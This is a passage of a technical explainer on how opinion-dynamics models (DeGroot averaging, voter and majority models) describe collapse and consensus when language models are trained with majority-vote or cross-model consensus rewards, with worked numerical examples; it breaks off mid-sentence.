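# Opinion dynamics as a model of collapse in language models rewarded for consensus

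## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself, and how opinion models describe it

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and its parameters determine the probability of each token. Developers commonly finish its training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. In mathematics, the score usually comes from an answer key. Answer keys cost money to produce, and they don't exist for questions that nobody has solved.

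In 2025 several groups of researchers showed that a model can improve without an answer key. The model answers the same question many times, and the training program gives a reward of 1 to every response whose final answer is the most common in its group and 0 to the rest. Training with this majority-vote reward is one kind of consensus-rewarded training, in which the reward measures agreement among a model's own samples or among copies of the model.

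The gains often do not last. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model this way on about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy on problems from other competitions at first rose about as fast as it did when training used an answer key, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, and then fell. By the end, the model wrote near-random tokens followed by a template answer that hardly depended on the question. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tuned five rewards computed from a model's own outputs and saw the same rise and fall under nearly all settings, though tuning changed when the fall began.

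This kind of training can fail in two distinct ways. In lock-in, the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer to a question, and further training does not change that. In collective collapse, the model gives the same answer, or follows the same task-unrelated rule, on many different questions. The trainer wants lock-in when the answer is correct, but never wants collective collapse.

Groups of people also converge on one view, split, or keep arguing. Since the 1950s, opinion dynamics, a branch of applied mathematics, has modelled how this happens. In many of its models, the majority view pulls individuals towards it, which makes them a natural comparison for majority-vote training. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of the training update.

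### One update, from samples to parameters

The model is a policy, written π, when viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For a question x, π(y | x) is the probability of response y, which includes the written reasoning and the final answer. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that end in it. These sums form the answer distribution, and most of the theory in this area uses only that distribution.

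An update begins with K sampled responses to the question; K is the group size. A short program extracts the final answer from each response, counts the answers and picks the most frequent, typically breaking ties at random. Response i then gets its reward rᵢ, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The correct answer appears nowhere in this calculation. The optimiser moves the parameters θ by

Δθ = η · (1/K) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), with Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

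This is REINFORCE, the classical policy-gradient method, with the group's mean reward as a baseline. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of response i fastest, and η is the step size. The advantage Aᵢ scales the step and sets its sign, so responses with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable.

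*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the variant that many later runs use, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It divides by the spread of the rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

GRPO also limits how far one update can change a probability and penalizes departures from an earlier model. The useful feature for the comparison with opinion models is that a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses to the same question.

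Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, worked out the drift, or expected change per update, for questions with two possible answers. With groups of three, plain REINFORCE, REINFORCE with a mean baseline and GRPO have the same drift up to a constant factor, so switching between them changes only the speed. In larger groups, their drifts differ by more than a constant factor.

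### A group of eight

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 36. The model currently gives 34 with probability 0.50, 36 with 0.30, and 40 and 50 with 0.10 each. Of eight sampled responses, five give 34, two give 36, and one gives 40. The majority answer is 34, so those five responses get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

Following the effect on the answer distribution requires logits. With two answers, an answer's logit z is its log-odds, so its probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With more than two, each answer has its own logit and its probability is proportional to exp(z). If every logit can move freely, each answer's logit changes by the answer's share of the group times its advantage, times the step size (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *The Race Is Decided Early!*). The table applies this update with GRPO advantages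 and a step size of 0.1, which is large enough to make the movement visible.

| Answer | Votes | Reward | Advantage | Logit change ÷ η | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 5 | 1 | +0.775 | +0.484 | 0.500 | 0.518 |
| 36 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.291 | −0.323 | 0.300 | 0.287 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | −1.291 | −0.161 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 50 | 0 | none | none | 0 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

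REINFORCE with the mean baseline gives logit changes of +0.234, −0.156 and −0.078, in the same proportions as before but about half the size. Under either method, the logit of the correct answer, 36, falls twice as far as that of 40. Both answers have the same advantage, but 36 appears twice in the group, so the penalty is applied twice. The vote therefore most reduces the logit of the most common losing answer. The answer 50 is absent from the sample, so its logit does not change, and its probability falls slightly only because the probabilities must add to one.

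Scoring the same eight responses against an answer key would have had the opposite effect. Two responses would get a reward of 1 and six a reward of 0, which would raise the logit of the answer 36 by 0.433 and lower that of 34 by 0.361.

The poll is also noisy. With these starting probabilities, 36 gets more votes than 34 in about one in five groups of eight, and the update then favours 36. Early in training, this can change which answer eventually becomes most probable. Later it happens rarely, and the updates also diminish, because a unanimous group has identical rewards, which makes every advantage zero and produces no update. Once 34 has a probability of 0.95, about two in three groups of eight are unanimous. Hwang and colleagues treat a question as decided when one answer reaches 0.95. In the question sets that they kept training for 300 steps, they counted 1,792 decided questions, and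 no other answer ever overtook the winner on any of them.

This example simplifies by treating the logits as free parameters. In a network, all answers share the same parameters, and a matrix called the kernel determines how much an update on one answer or question changes the logits of another.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known method built on this update is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It is called "test-time" because the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, without their answers. In their main experiments, Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question for the vote, then used 32 of those for the GRPO update.

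On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, TTRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, an easier set, it raised accuracy from 46.7% to 83.4%. But the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and a general-purpose Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. Gains were also smaller on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

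The method helps on AIME even though, at the start of training, the vote picked the correct answer on only 37% of the questions. But 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given, because the model's wrong answers were scattered. The untrained model's most frequent answer accounted for just 16.6% of its responses. When that answer was wrong, most other responses were wrong too, but they differed from it and so correctly received zero. If eight responses contain one wrong answer twice and six other wrong answers once each, six of the eight rewards are right. In the worked group above, where errors concentrate on 34, only one is. A majority-vote reward is therefore least harmful when the model's wrong answers are scattered and most harmful when it keeps giving the same one. Even in the scattered group, though, the only two responses that training reinforces are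 wrong.

Any theory of the method also has to explain another result from Zuo and colleagues. After training on AMC, another competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy more than 20 points above what the original model reached by majority vote. If training only made the model settle on its most common initial answer to each question, accuracy would stop at about the original majority-vote level. So training on some questions must improve the model's answers to others.

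### Entropy, pass@k and the reference policy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For an answer distribution it is H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. In the worked example, the single update lowers it from 1.168 to 1.154. In entropy collapse, the policy's entropy falls towards zero and repeated samples become nearly identical. He et al. found that majority-vote training lowers entropy faster than training on true answers does.

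Training logs usually report entropy over tokens, which can be high even when the final answers have no variety. The collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues, for example, produced a very high-entropy string of tokens before its fixed answer. Researchers who make claims about diversity should therefore specify whether they measured the entropy of tokens or of final answers.

A second measure, pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and average over questions

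1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n contain no correct one. For the group of eight above, with two correct responses, pass@1 comes out at 0.25 and pass@4 at 0.79, while the majority vote is simply wrong. The gap can be large in practice: the code model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of problems with one sample, and with 100 samples a further-trained version found a correct program for 77.5%. That gap is what lock-in on a wrong answer destroys. Once 34 holds nearly all the probability, drawing more samples recovers almost nothing, although the majority vote is no worse than it was before.

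Most training runs penalize the trained policy π for departing from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as the trained policy puts probability on responses to which the reference policy gave little. β varies a lot between studies. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while Shafayat and colleagues set it to 0.001.

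### What an opinion model consists of

*Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) reduces the field's many models to a common form. Each model has a network of agents connected by edges that carry influence, a starting opinion for each agent, and an update function that gives an agent's next opinion from the current ones. It must also specify whether all agents update at once or in turn. Opinions may be discrete (for or against) or numbers on a scale.

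An agent's next opinion depends on the update function as well as on its neighbours' opinions. For example, an agent might have three neighbours, two holding +1 and one holding −1. In the voter model, it copies a neighbour at random, so it adopts +1 with probability two thirds. In a majority model, it adopts +1 for certain. In an averaging model, it moves to the mean, 1/3, which none of its neighbours holds.

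Such a population can end in consensus, where everyone holds one opinion, or in polarization, where opposed camps have each settled. Disagreement can also last without forming camps, either because many opinions survive side by side or because individuals keep changing their minds while the overall mix stays the same. Shirzadi and colleagues use "polarization" more broadly, for any settled state short of consensus. The narrower sense, confident camps, is more useful for training runs, where confidence is one of the two things measured. Averaging models rarely polarize on their own. *Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2026) notes that modellers produce camps by adding something to these models, such as hostile links or stubborn agents, who never change opinion.

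In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe three basic mechanisms of influence that underlie the update functions, for opinions on a scale with a neutral point. Under assimilation, an agent moves towards the opinion it hears, and under distancing it moves away. Under directional updating, it moves in the direction of the message whatever its own position, so a positive message makes even a strongly positive agent more positive. They point out that only directional updating is self-reinforcing. An agent that hears its own opinion repeated back moves further from neutral under this rule but stays where it was under the other two.

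A model trained on its own majority vote is in that position. With two possible answers, the logit is an opinion on a scale where zero is neutral, and the vote on average returns the side the logit is already on. This is a reason to prefer directional updating to the better-known averaging models when describing how the model's opinion on a single question changes.

*Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), an earlier review, criticizes modellers for turning whatever social mechanisms they found reasonable into mathematical rules, often without reference to sociological studies. This weakens opinion dynamics as a science of people, because the update rule is a guess. It doesn't matter for a training run, where the rule is a few lines of code that anyone can read, and the only open question is whether an opinion model has the same rule.

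### Three correspondences

Three ways of defining the agents recur in the literature, and conclusions that hold for one can be false for another.

| | Agents | Opinions | How influence travels | Consensus means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One question | An imagined large population, with shares equal to the answer probabilities | Final answers | K samples serve as a poll, and the update shifts the shares | Lock-in |
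| (b) Many questions | The training questions | Each question's logit or leading answer | Shared parameters act as the network | Collective collapse |
| (c) Several models | The models themselves | Each model's answers | Models label or reward one another's responses | All models give the same answers |

In the last column, "consensus" means very different things under (a) and (b). Under (a), consensus is good or bad depending on which answer wins. Under (b), it is a failure, because different questions have different answers. The desired outcome under (b) is polarization, where the model is confident in its answer to each question and gives different answers to different questions.

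Correspondence (a) is the closest of the three. The group of eight in the worked example is already an opinion poll followed by a shift in public opinion. Correspondence (b) is interesting because He and colleagues found that, over 600 updates, training on 128 questions or fewer stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. An account of one question at a time cannot include the number of questions. Ding includes it by treating questions as the interacting parts of a magnet, coupled only through a parameter that they all share. For correspondence (c), *Co-RL* (2026) trains a cohort of models that label one another's responses by majority vote, so the models are agents in the ordinary sense.

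### What the correspondences leave out

Training has no equivalent of the agents in (a). In one classic majority model, from the physicist Serge Galam, people meet in random groups and everyone in a group adopts its majority view. Under that model, three dissenters in the worked example would switch to 34. In training, no response changes its answer. The eight responses are generated separately, the program discards them after the update, and the next eight are drawn from a slightly altered distribution. This difference doesn't matter for a theory that tracks only the share of each opinion, but results that depend on who talks to whom, or on an individual's memory, do not carry over. The correspondence also ignores reasoning, so two responses that reach 34 by different routes count as the same opinion, even though they are different strings of tokens and contribute differently to the gradient.

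With (b) the agents persist, but they influence one another differently from people. An agent in a network model consults its neighbours and then revises its own view. Here one update moves every question, including those outside the current batch, and the size and direction of each movement depend on the kernel. Question A's effect on question B depends on A's vote and not on B's currently favoured answer, so this is again directional updating rather than conformity. A question whose samples all agree produces zero advantages and so has no influence on the others, whereas the most confident members of a human group are often the most influential. The kernel, and therefore the network, also changes as the model learns.

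Under (c), where the agents are literal, each model is itself a distribution over answers, so it resembles a small population more than a person with a view. Models with similar training data are also likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses.

In all three correspondences, truth counts as just another opinion. This is deliberate in opinion dynamics, where Starnini and colleagues define an opinion as a subjective view, in contrast to a statement that is true independently of any individual. Majority-vote training has the same property by construction, since relabelling the answers would not change the update. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the vote. Finite groups of sampled answers sometimes miss the model's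 most probable answer, which larger groups correct. The most probable answer may also be wrong, and this error is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Correcting it requires something beyond the vote, such as the external tool that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to check popular answers before rewarding them.

However, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that held-out problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong acquired a correct majority at about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. The suggested reason is that the updates from errors on different questions point in unrelated directions and cancel within a batch, leaving what the updates from correct votes have in common. The reward for a single question does not depend on which answer is true, but training can still favor true answers through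 shared parameters if the errors are scattered. This may also be why TTRL exceeded the original model's majority vote. An opinion model without any link between agents cannot reproduce the effect.

### What the comparison has to predict

Many opinion models reach consensus if they include any pull towards the majority, so a collapsed language model's resemblance to a unanimous crowd doesn't support any one of them in particular. Starnini et al. make a related point about people, that different mechanisms of influence produce identical changes of opinion in some situations. Opinion models are also not needed to show that rewarding the majority answer makes it more probable. He et al. proved without one that a policy converges on its initial majority answer if that answer remains the majority and each update raises its probability.

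To be useful, an opinion model should therefore predict a number or an event that is not obvious from the description of training alone, such as a threshold at which behaviour changes, a rate, or the outcome of a particular run. The prediction should be made before the run, and it should be possible for the results to contradict it.

A few results already meet that standard. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) calculated the ratio between the amounts of exploration that two kinds of run would need to escape collapse. For the majority-vote reward, the calculated ratio was 2.07, and two pairs of runs gave 1.89 and 2.13. The same theory gives 6.55 for a closely related reward, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. Before training began, Hwang and colleagues forecast which answer would win each question. Their forecasts used no fitted constants but still beat a statistical model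 refitted on the actual outcomes. A simpler law that ignored most of the kernel did so badly that its step size had to be multiplied by 12 to 40.

The theory in Ding predicts a critical number of questions above which collective collapse sets in, and how that number depends on the strength of the coupling. Simulations of the simplified model confirmed this. In a small real network, predictions from the initial kernel correctly ranked runs by their risk of collapse, but as yes-or-no forecasts they were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

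## Averaging models and training on the consensus of several models

The best-known opinion model, described by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, assumes that people compromise. Each member of a group holds a number, such as an estimate or a probability, and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the group's numbers. The model predicts where the group will end up and how fast it will get there. Both predictions fail for a single language model trained on its own majority vote. For several language models that exchange messages, the prediction of speed holds up much better than the prediction of where they end up.

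### The DeGroot model

Let x(t) be the list of all the agents' opinions after t rounds, and let W be a matrix whose entry wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to 1. One round is then

x(t+1) = W x(t).

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together guarantee consensus from any starting point. Every agent must be able to influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, which rules out isolated camps. At least one agent must also give some weight to its own opinion, which rules out endless cycling, as when two agents each adopt the other's opinion completely and so swap views forever. Every agent's opinion then eventually contains a share of every starting opinion, so the highest and lowest opinions move inwards and the gap between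 them shrinks towards zero.

The point of agreement follows from a quantity that averaging leaves unchanged. Give each agent an influence πⱼ, with the influences adding up to 1, such that

πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ wᵢⱼ.

An agent is therefore influential if influential agents give it weight. The average of the opinions weighted by these influences, Σ πᵢxᵢ, stays the same from round to round. At consensus every opinion equals some value c, so the weighted average is also c. Since that average has not changed, c equals Σ πᵢxᵢ(0), the weighted average of the starting opinions.

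The speed of convergence depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of opinions. The pattern in which everyone agrees has eigenvalue 1, because averaging doesn't change it. Every other pattern is a form of disagreement, and the one that fades most slowly has the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value, λ₂. In the long run, each round multiplies disagreement by |λ₂|, so it halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds.

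Suppose three agents estimate the answer to a question. A and C each give half their weight to themselves and half to B. B gives half to itself and a quarter to each of the others. A and B start at 34, and C starts at 40.

| Round | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 | 40 | 6 |
| 1 | 34 | 35.5 | 37 | 3 |
| 2 | 34.75 | 35.5 | 36.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 35.125 | 35.5 | 35.875 | 0.75 |
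| Limit | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 0 |

A, B and C have influences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the group settles on 35.5. The second eigenvalue is 0.5, so the gap halves every round. If B rather than C had started at 40, the group would have settled on 37, because B has twice C's influence.

### When the average is accurate

Whether 35.5 is a good estimate depends on the errors in the starting opinions. Suppose each opinion is the truth plus an independent error with mean zero and variance s². The consensus then has an error variance of s² Σ πᵢ². With n equally influential agents this is s²/n, so the consensus of a large group is very accurate. In the example it is 0.375 s², slightly worse than the 0.333 s² that equal influence would give. But if one agent held half of the influence, the variance would never fall below s²/4, however many others joined.

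The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that, as a group grows, its consensus converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to populations of language models and calls it "herding" when a few agents keep most of the influence.

The result also needs the errors to be independent. If every pair of errors has correlation r, then n equally influential agents are only as informative as

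n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.5, a thousand agents are worth slightly less than two. Rearranging the network can fix excessive influence, but it can't fix this.

### Why averaging fails for one model's own votes

A majority vote among A, B and C would have picked 34. Averaging gives 35.5, which none of them gave as an answer, and on a multiple-choice question a value halfway between two options would be meaningless.

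A fairer use of the model treats each opinion as a whole distribution over answers, which is closer to DeGroot's original idea. A and B then start with all their probability on 34, and C starts with all of its probability on 40. All three end up giving 34 a probability of 0.75 and 40 a probability of 0.25, so they agree completely but are less certain than when they began.

If the agents are K samples from one model, they all come from the same answer distribution. Averaging K identical distributions leaves the distribution unchanged, so an averaging model predicts that training will change nothing. Under majority voting, however, an answer with probability 0.60 wins in a group of three 64.8% of the time, and the reward then makes it even more probable.

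The entropy of a mixture of distributions is never lower than the average entropy of its components, so a round of averaging can't reduce the group's mean entropy if each agent counts in proportion to its influence. Entropy collapse is a fall in this kind of quantity, so averaging can't produce it, whatever the weights. Averaging also keeps populations that start with 49% and 51% support for an answer two points apart, whereas majority-vote training, apart from sampling noise, sends them to opposite extremes.

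### Averaging models fitted to conversations between language models

Averaging models are more likely to fit when the agents are separate and read one another's answers. Yazici and colleagues assigned 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents supportive, opposed or neutral positions on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism. The agents exchanged written messages with their network neighbours for 80 rounds, and a separate model scored each message for its stance. The prompts specified how much weight each agent should give its own view and its neighbours' views.

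The agents usually converged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their opinions ended at 0.083 on average, and the time it took for disagreement to halve closely matched the eigenvalue formula across 110 runs. This supports the theory well, though the test was slightly easy because the prompts contained the weights from which Yazici and colleagues calculated the eigenvalue.

DeGroot's formula predicted whether the final consensus would be for, neutral or against with 32% accuracy, no better than the 33% expected from guessing. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin even when most members had started in favour, and they leaned towards veganism.

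A small constant pull towards an opinion that the model already favours can explain both results. Suppose that in each round every agent averages as before, then moves 5% of the way towards the same fixed opinion. Differences between agents then shrink by a factor of 0.95|λ₂| per round instead of |λ₂|, a difference that is hard to notice. But after 80 rounds only 0.95⁸⁰, or about 2%, of the group's starting average remains.

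In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted eight opinion-dynamics models to discussions among 30 LLM agents and found a pull towards a fixed opinion. The agents used Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding a fixed bias towards one opinion cut the error in the predicted mean by up to 88%, while adding a weight on each agent's starting opinion, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, made almost no difference. The fitted weight on the bias was between 0.17 and 0.37 per time step, compared with 0.004 to 0.17 for the weight on neighbours. In several cases, a model with no social influence predicted best. Probine and colleagues caution that the bias term may also reflect effects of the prompts and of their method for measuring stance.

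*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measured neighbours' influence more directly, by showing a model a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varying that opinion, and taking the slope of the model's response. A slope of 0 means the model ignores the neighbour, and a slope of 1 means it adopts the neighbour's view. The slopes were 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. A number with no speaker attached had about the same effect, so the slope seems to measure how a model weighs evidence in general.

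These slopes look like entries for W, but they predicted group behaviour badly. In written discussions among six copies of one model, copies of the two models with the lowest slopes converged, with average spreads of 3.0 points for Claude and 4.6 for GPT-5.5. Copies of each of the other three models stayed between 59 and 76 points apart. DeepSeek moved the most towards a single neighbour but hardly at all towards a group that argued in prose.

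Yang proved that rules that simply add up neighbours' pulls cannot behave this way. The evidence against such rules is only suggestive, because the single-neighbour test used numbers while the group test used prose, and the negative relation between the two measures across 15 models had a p-value of 0.07. When Yang measured a group's pull in prose, a stronger pull predicted more convergence, with a correlation of −0.70 between pull and final spread across 16 models.

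In the same experiments, the hidden pull also appeared on questions of fact. Groups of Qwen agents that discussed how much of the Earth is water ended at 71% whatever their starting estimates. DeepSeek and Gemini groups ended close to their starting average, as DeGroot's model predicts. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, likewise argue that the classical models leave out an agent's internal belief.

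Other results depend just as much on the language model. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that averaging models fitted five-agent dialogues well for DeepSeek V3 and poorly for Mistral Large. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), simulated agents could reject an argument and move a step away from it, which no averaging rule permits. Groups converged more easily when the network mixed the opposing camps, but the two language models tested still behaved differently on comparable networks.

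*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* describes 1,280 simulations on medical statements, in which adding specialist models more than doubled the shift in consensus. Simple opinion models reproduced the outcomes only for groups made up entirely of generalists.

### Training on agreement reached in debate

None of these conversations changes a model's parameters. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, went further and trained models on the agreement, using a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA).

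In a method tested by Samanta and colleagues, three copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the other two responses and answers again, and the majority answer from this second round becomes the label. The training program sorts the second-round responses by whether they match the label. The researchers compared four ways of training on the sorted responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of majority responses relative to minority ones, was among the strongest. The experiments used four models with two to eight billion parameters and 1,500 training questions from each dataset.

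MACA computes its labels before training and keeps them fixed, whereas TTRL takes a new vote at every update, so each change in the policy affects the next label. In MACA, changes in the policy affect the labels only when the whole procedure repeats. Samanta and colleagues ran it up to three times. After the first pass, accuracy mostly rose by another one to three points, with occasional dips. Three passes are too few to rule out the kind of collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw after hundreds of updates.

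On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, three copies of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model all agreed after debate on 13.4% of questions before training and 43.4% after training. The trained copies agreed unanimously on only 27.2% of questions in the first round, before reading one another's responses, so reading them still increased agreement.

Some of this increase came from learning to finish responses within the experiments' 256-token limit. The share of responses with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. Samanta and colleagues also measured how often 20 samples from one model matched their own majority answer, with and without the limit. On the harder MATH problems, the same Qwen model's agreement rose from 12.0% to 27.8% with the limit, but only from 50.4% to 57.2% without it. On GSM8K, agreement still rose by 25 percentage points without the limit.

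Accuracy also improved. On MATH, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model went from 22.9% to 46.0% when answering alone, and from 32.8% to 59.7% when taking the majority answer after debate. Training with DPO on debate labels gave 60.8% after debate, compared with 61.8% when the labels came from the answer key.

It's less clear how much of the gain comes from debate. On GSM8K, MACA raised the Llama model's accuracy by 18.2 points, while TTRL-style training on a single-round vote lowered it by 13.5. But the two runs used different optimisers, and DPO on the single-round vote raised accuracy by 12.9 points, so most of the difference was due to the optimiser. On MATH, DPO raised accuracy by 3.7 points with the single-round vote and 17.1 with debate, which is much better evidence that debate helped.

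Samanta and colleagues reported agreement with the majority answer, but not entropy or the number of distinct answers. They treated the rise in agreement as an improvement, although it is also a loss of answer diversity. On MATH, pass@20 rose by up to 22.4 points, so training evidently didn't increase agreement by discarding correct answers. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of training because the untrained models often ran out of tokens.

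### Votes from different models

Three copies of one model begin with the same blind spots, so debate among them can't reveal an error that all three make. The obvious remedy is to add different models. *Co-RL* arranges its models in a ring, and each model's majority answer sets the rewards for the next. The models share no parameters, so they influence one another only through these rewards.

When two models choosing between two answers favour the same one, this rule makes each push the other further towards it, just as a model does under its own vote. If they disagree, each moves towards the other's answer until one changes sides, and then both move towards the answer they now share. A more confident model starts further from the point of indifference, and its logit moves more slowly because its samples vary less. With large vote groups and equal step sizes, both models therefore end up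 favouring the more confident model's original answer. The models move closer together while they disagree, as in averaging, but once they agree they don't stop at a compromise. The method helps only if the model that is right also tends to be the more confident one.

There is some evidence that using other models improves the reward. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that training on the consensus of different models raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for training on the model's own majority answer. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use no voting and instead reward a response according to the probability a separate model assigns it. The model being trained can't raise that reward merely by agreeing with itself, but it can by writing text to which the other model assigns a high probability, including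 mistakes both models make.

How much such methods can gain depends on how much errors differ between models, and they differ only to a limited extent. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 across families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.906 within a model and 0.591 between models for 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. By the formula given earlier, 30 of these estimates from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent estimates, and 30 from different models are equivalent to 1.65.

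These correlations come from the questions, since separate draws from a model are close to independent once the question is fixed. Drawing a larger group therefore can't reduce the correlations.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. Shared errors can make voting much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

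For training, the worst case is a panel that agrees unanimously on a wrong answer, because nothing in the vote then signals a problem. Liu derived its probability from three quantities: the models' average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and the chance s that a model in error gives the most tempting wrong answer. For M models it is

s^M × ∏ⱼ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1 and k = 1/ρ − 1.

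The product is the probability that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the probability that their errors then coincide. If four models are each right 60% of the time and s = 0.5, independent errors would produce a unanimous wrong answer on 0.16% of questions. The figure rises to 1.1% at the cross-family correlation of 0.47 and to 1.6% at the single-model correlation of 0.68. So changing from one model to four families removes only about a third of these errors if s stays the same.

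The value of s matters much more. Raising s to 0.87 while keeping the correlation at 0.47 brings the figure to about 10%. Liu's measurements fit this pattern. Unanimous wrong answers did not occur on two sets of competition problems, where wrong answers vary widely, but made up 14.3% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Cross-model consensus is therefore a better training signal for open-ended mathematics than for multiple-choice questions.

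All of these correlations describe models before they train on one another's labels. Each update towards another model's answer makes the two models' errors more alike, so a cohort's votes are most independent at the start of training and become less so as the models converge.

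## Copying at random: how diversity disappears without any preference

In DeGroot's model, an agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions around it. In the voter model, it copies one of those opinions at random, using the same weights as probabilities. In the earlier example, agents A and B started at 34 and C at 40, and averaging brought them all to 35.5. If they copy instead, they all end up at 34 three times out of four and at 40 the rest of the time. The average over many repetitions is still 35.5, but no group ever settles on that opinion.

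Agents in the voter model copy one another at random, without preferring any answer or counting a majority. Shirzadi and colleagues trace the model to Clifford and Sudbury, who proposed it to describe competition between species; the name came later.

### Why a group with no preferences becomes unanimous

*Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) describes a model that updates one voter at a time. Suppose each of N voters can copy any other, and a share ρ of them holds the answer 34. An update adds a supporter of 34 if the chosen voter holds a different answer and copies a supporter, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ. It removes one with probability ρ(1 − ρ). The two probabilities are equal, so the expected share of 34 never changes.

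The actual share changes by 1/N at a time and stops only at 0 or 1, where there is no other opinion left to copy. From any mixed state, some sequence of random copies can lead to 0 or 1, so a finite group eventually reaches one of them. The final share is 1 if 34 wins and 0 if it loses, so its expected value equals the probability that 34 wins. The expected share stays at ρ throughout, so that probability is ρ. An answer that starts with 30% of the voters therefore wins 30% of the time, whether or not it is correct.

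Redner gives the average time to consensus as

T = −N [ρ ln ρ + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)],

where one unit of time is N updates. With two opinions, this is N times the entropy of the starting distribution. For 64 voters split evenly, it comes to 44 units.

### Replacing the whole group at once

The Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of population genetics, replaces the whole population in each round. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* describes the procedure as picking a gene at random, putting a copy in the next generation, returning the original, and repeating until the new generation is as large as the old one. Language model training would work exactly like this if each update replaced the model's answer distribution with each answer's share of the sampled group.

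A convenient measure of diversity here is

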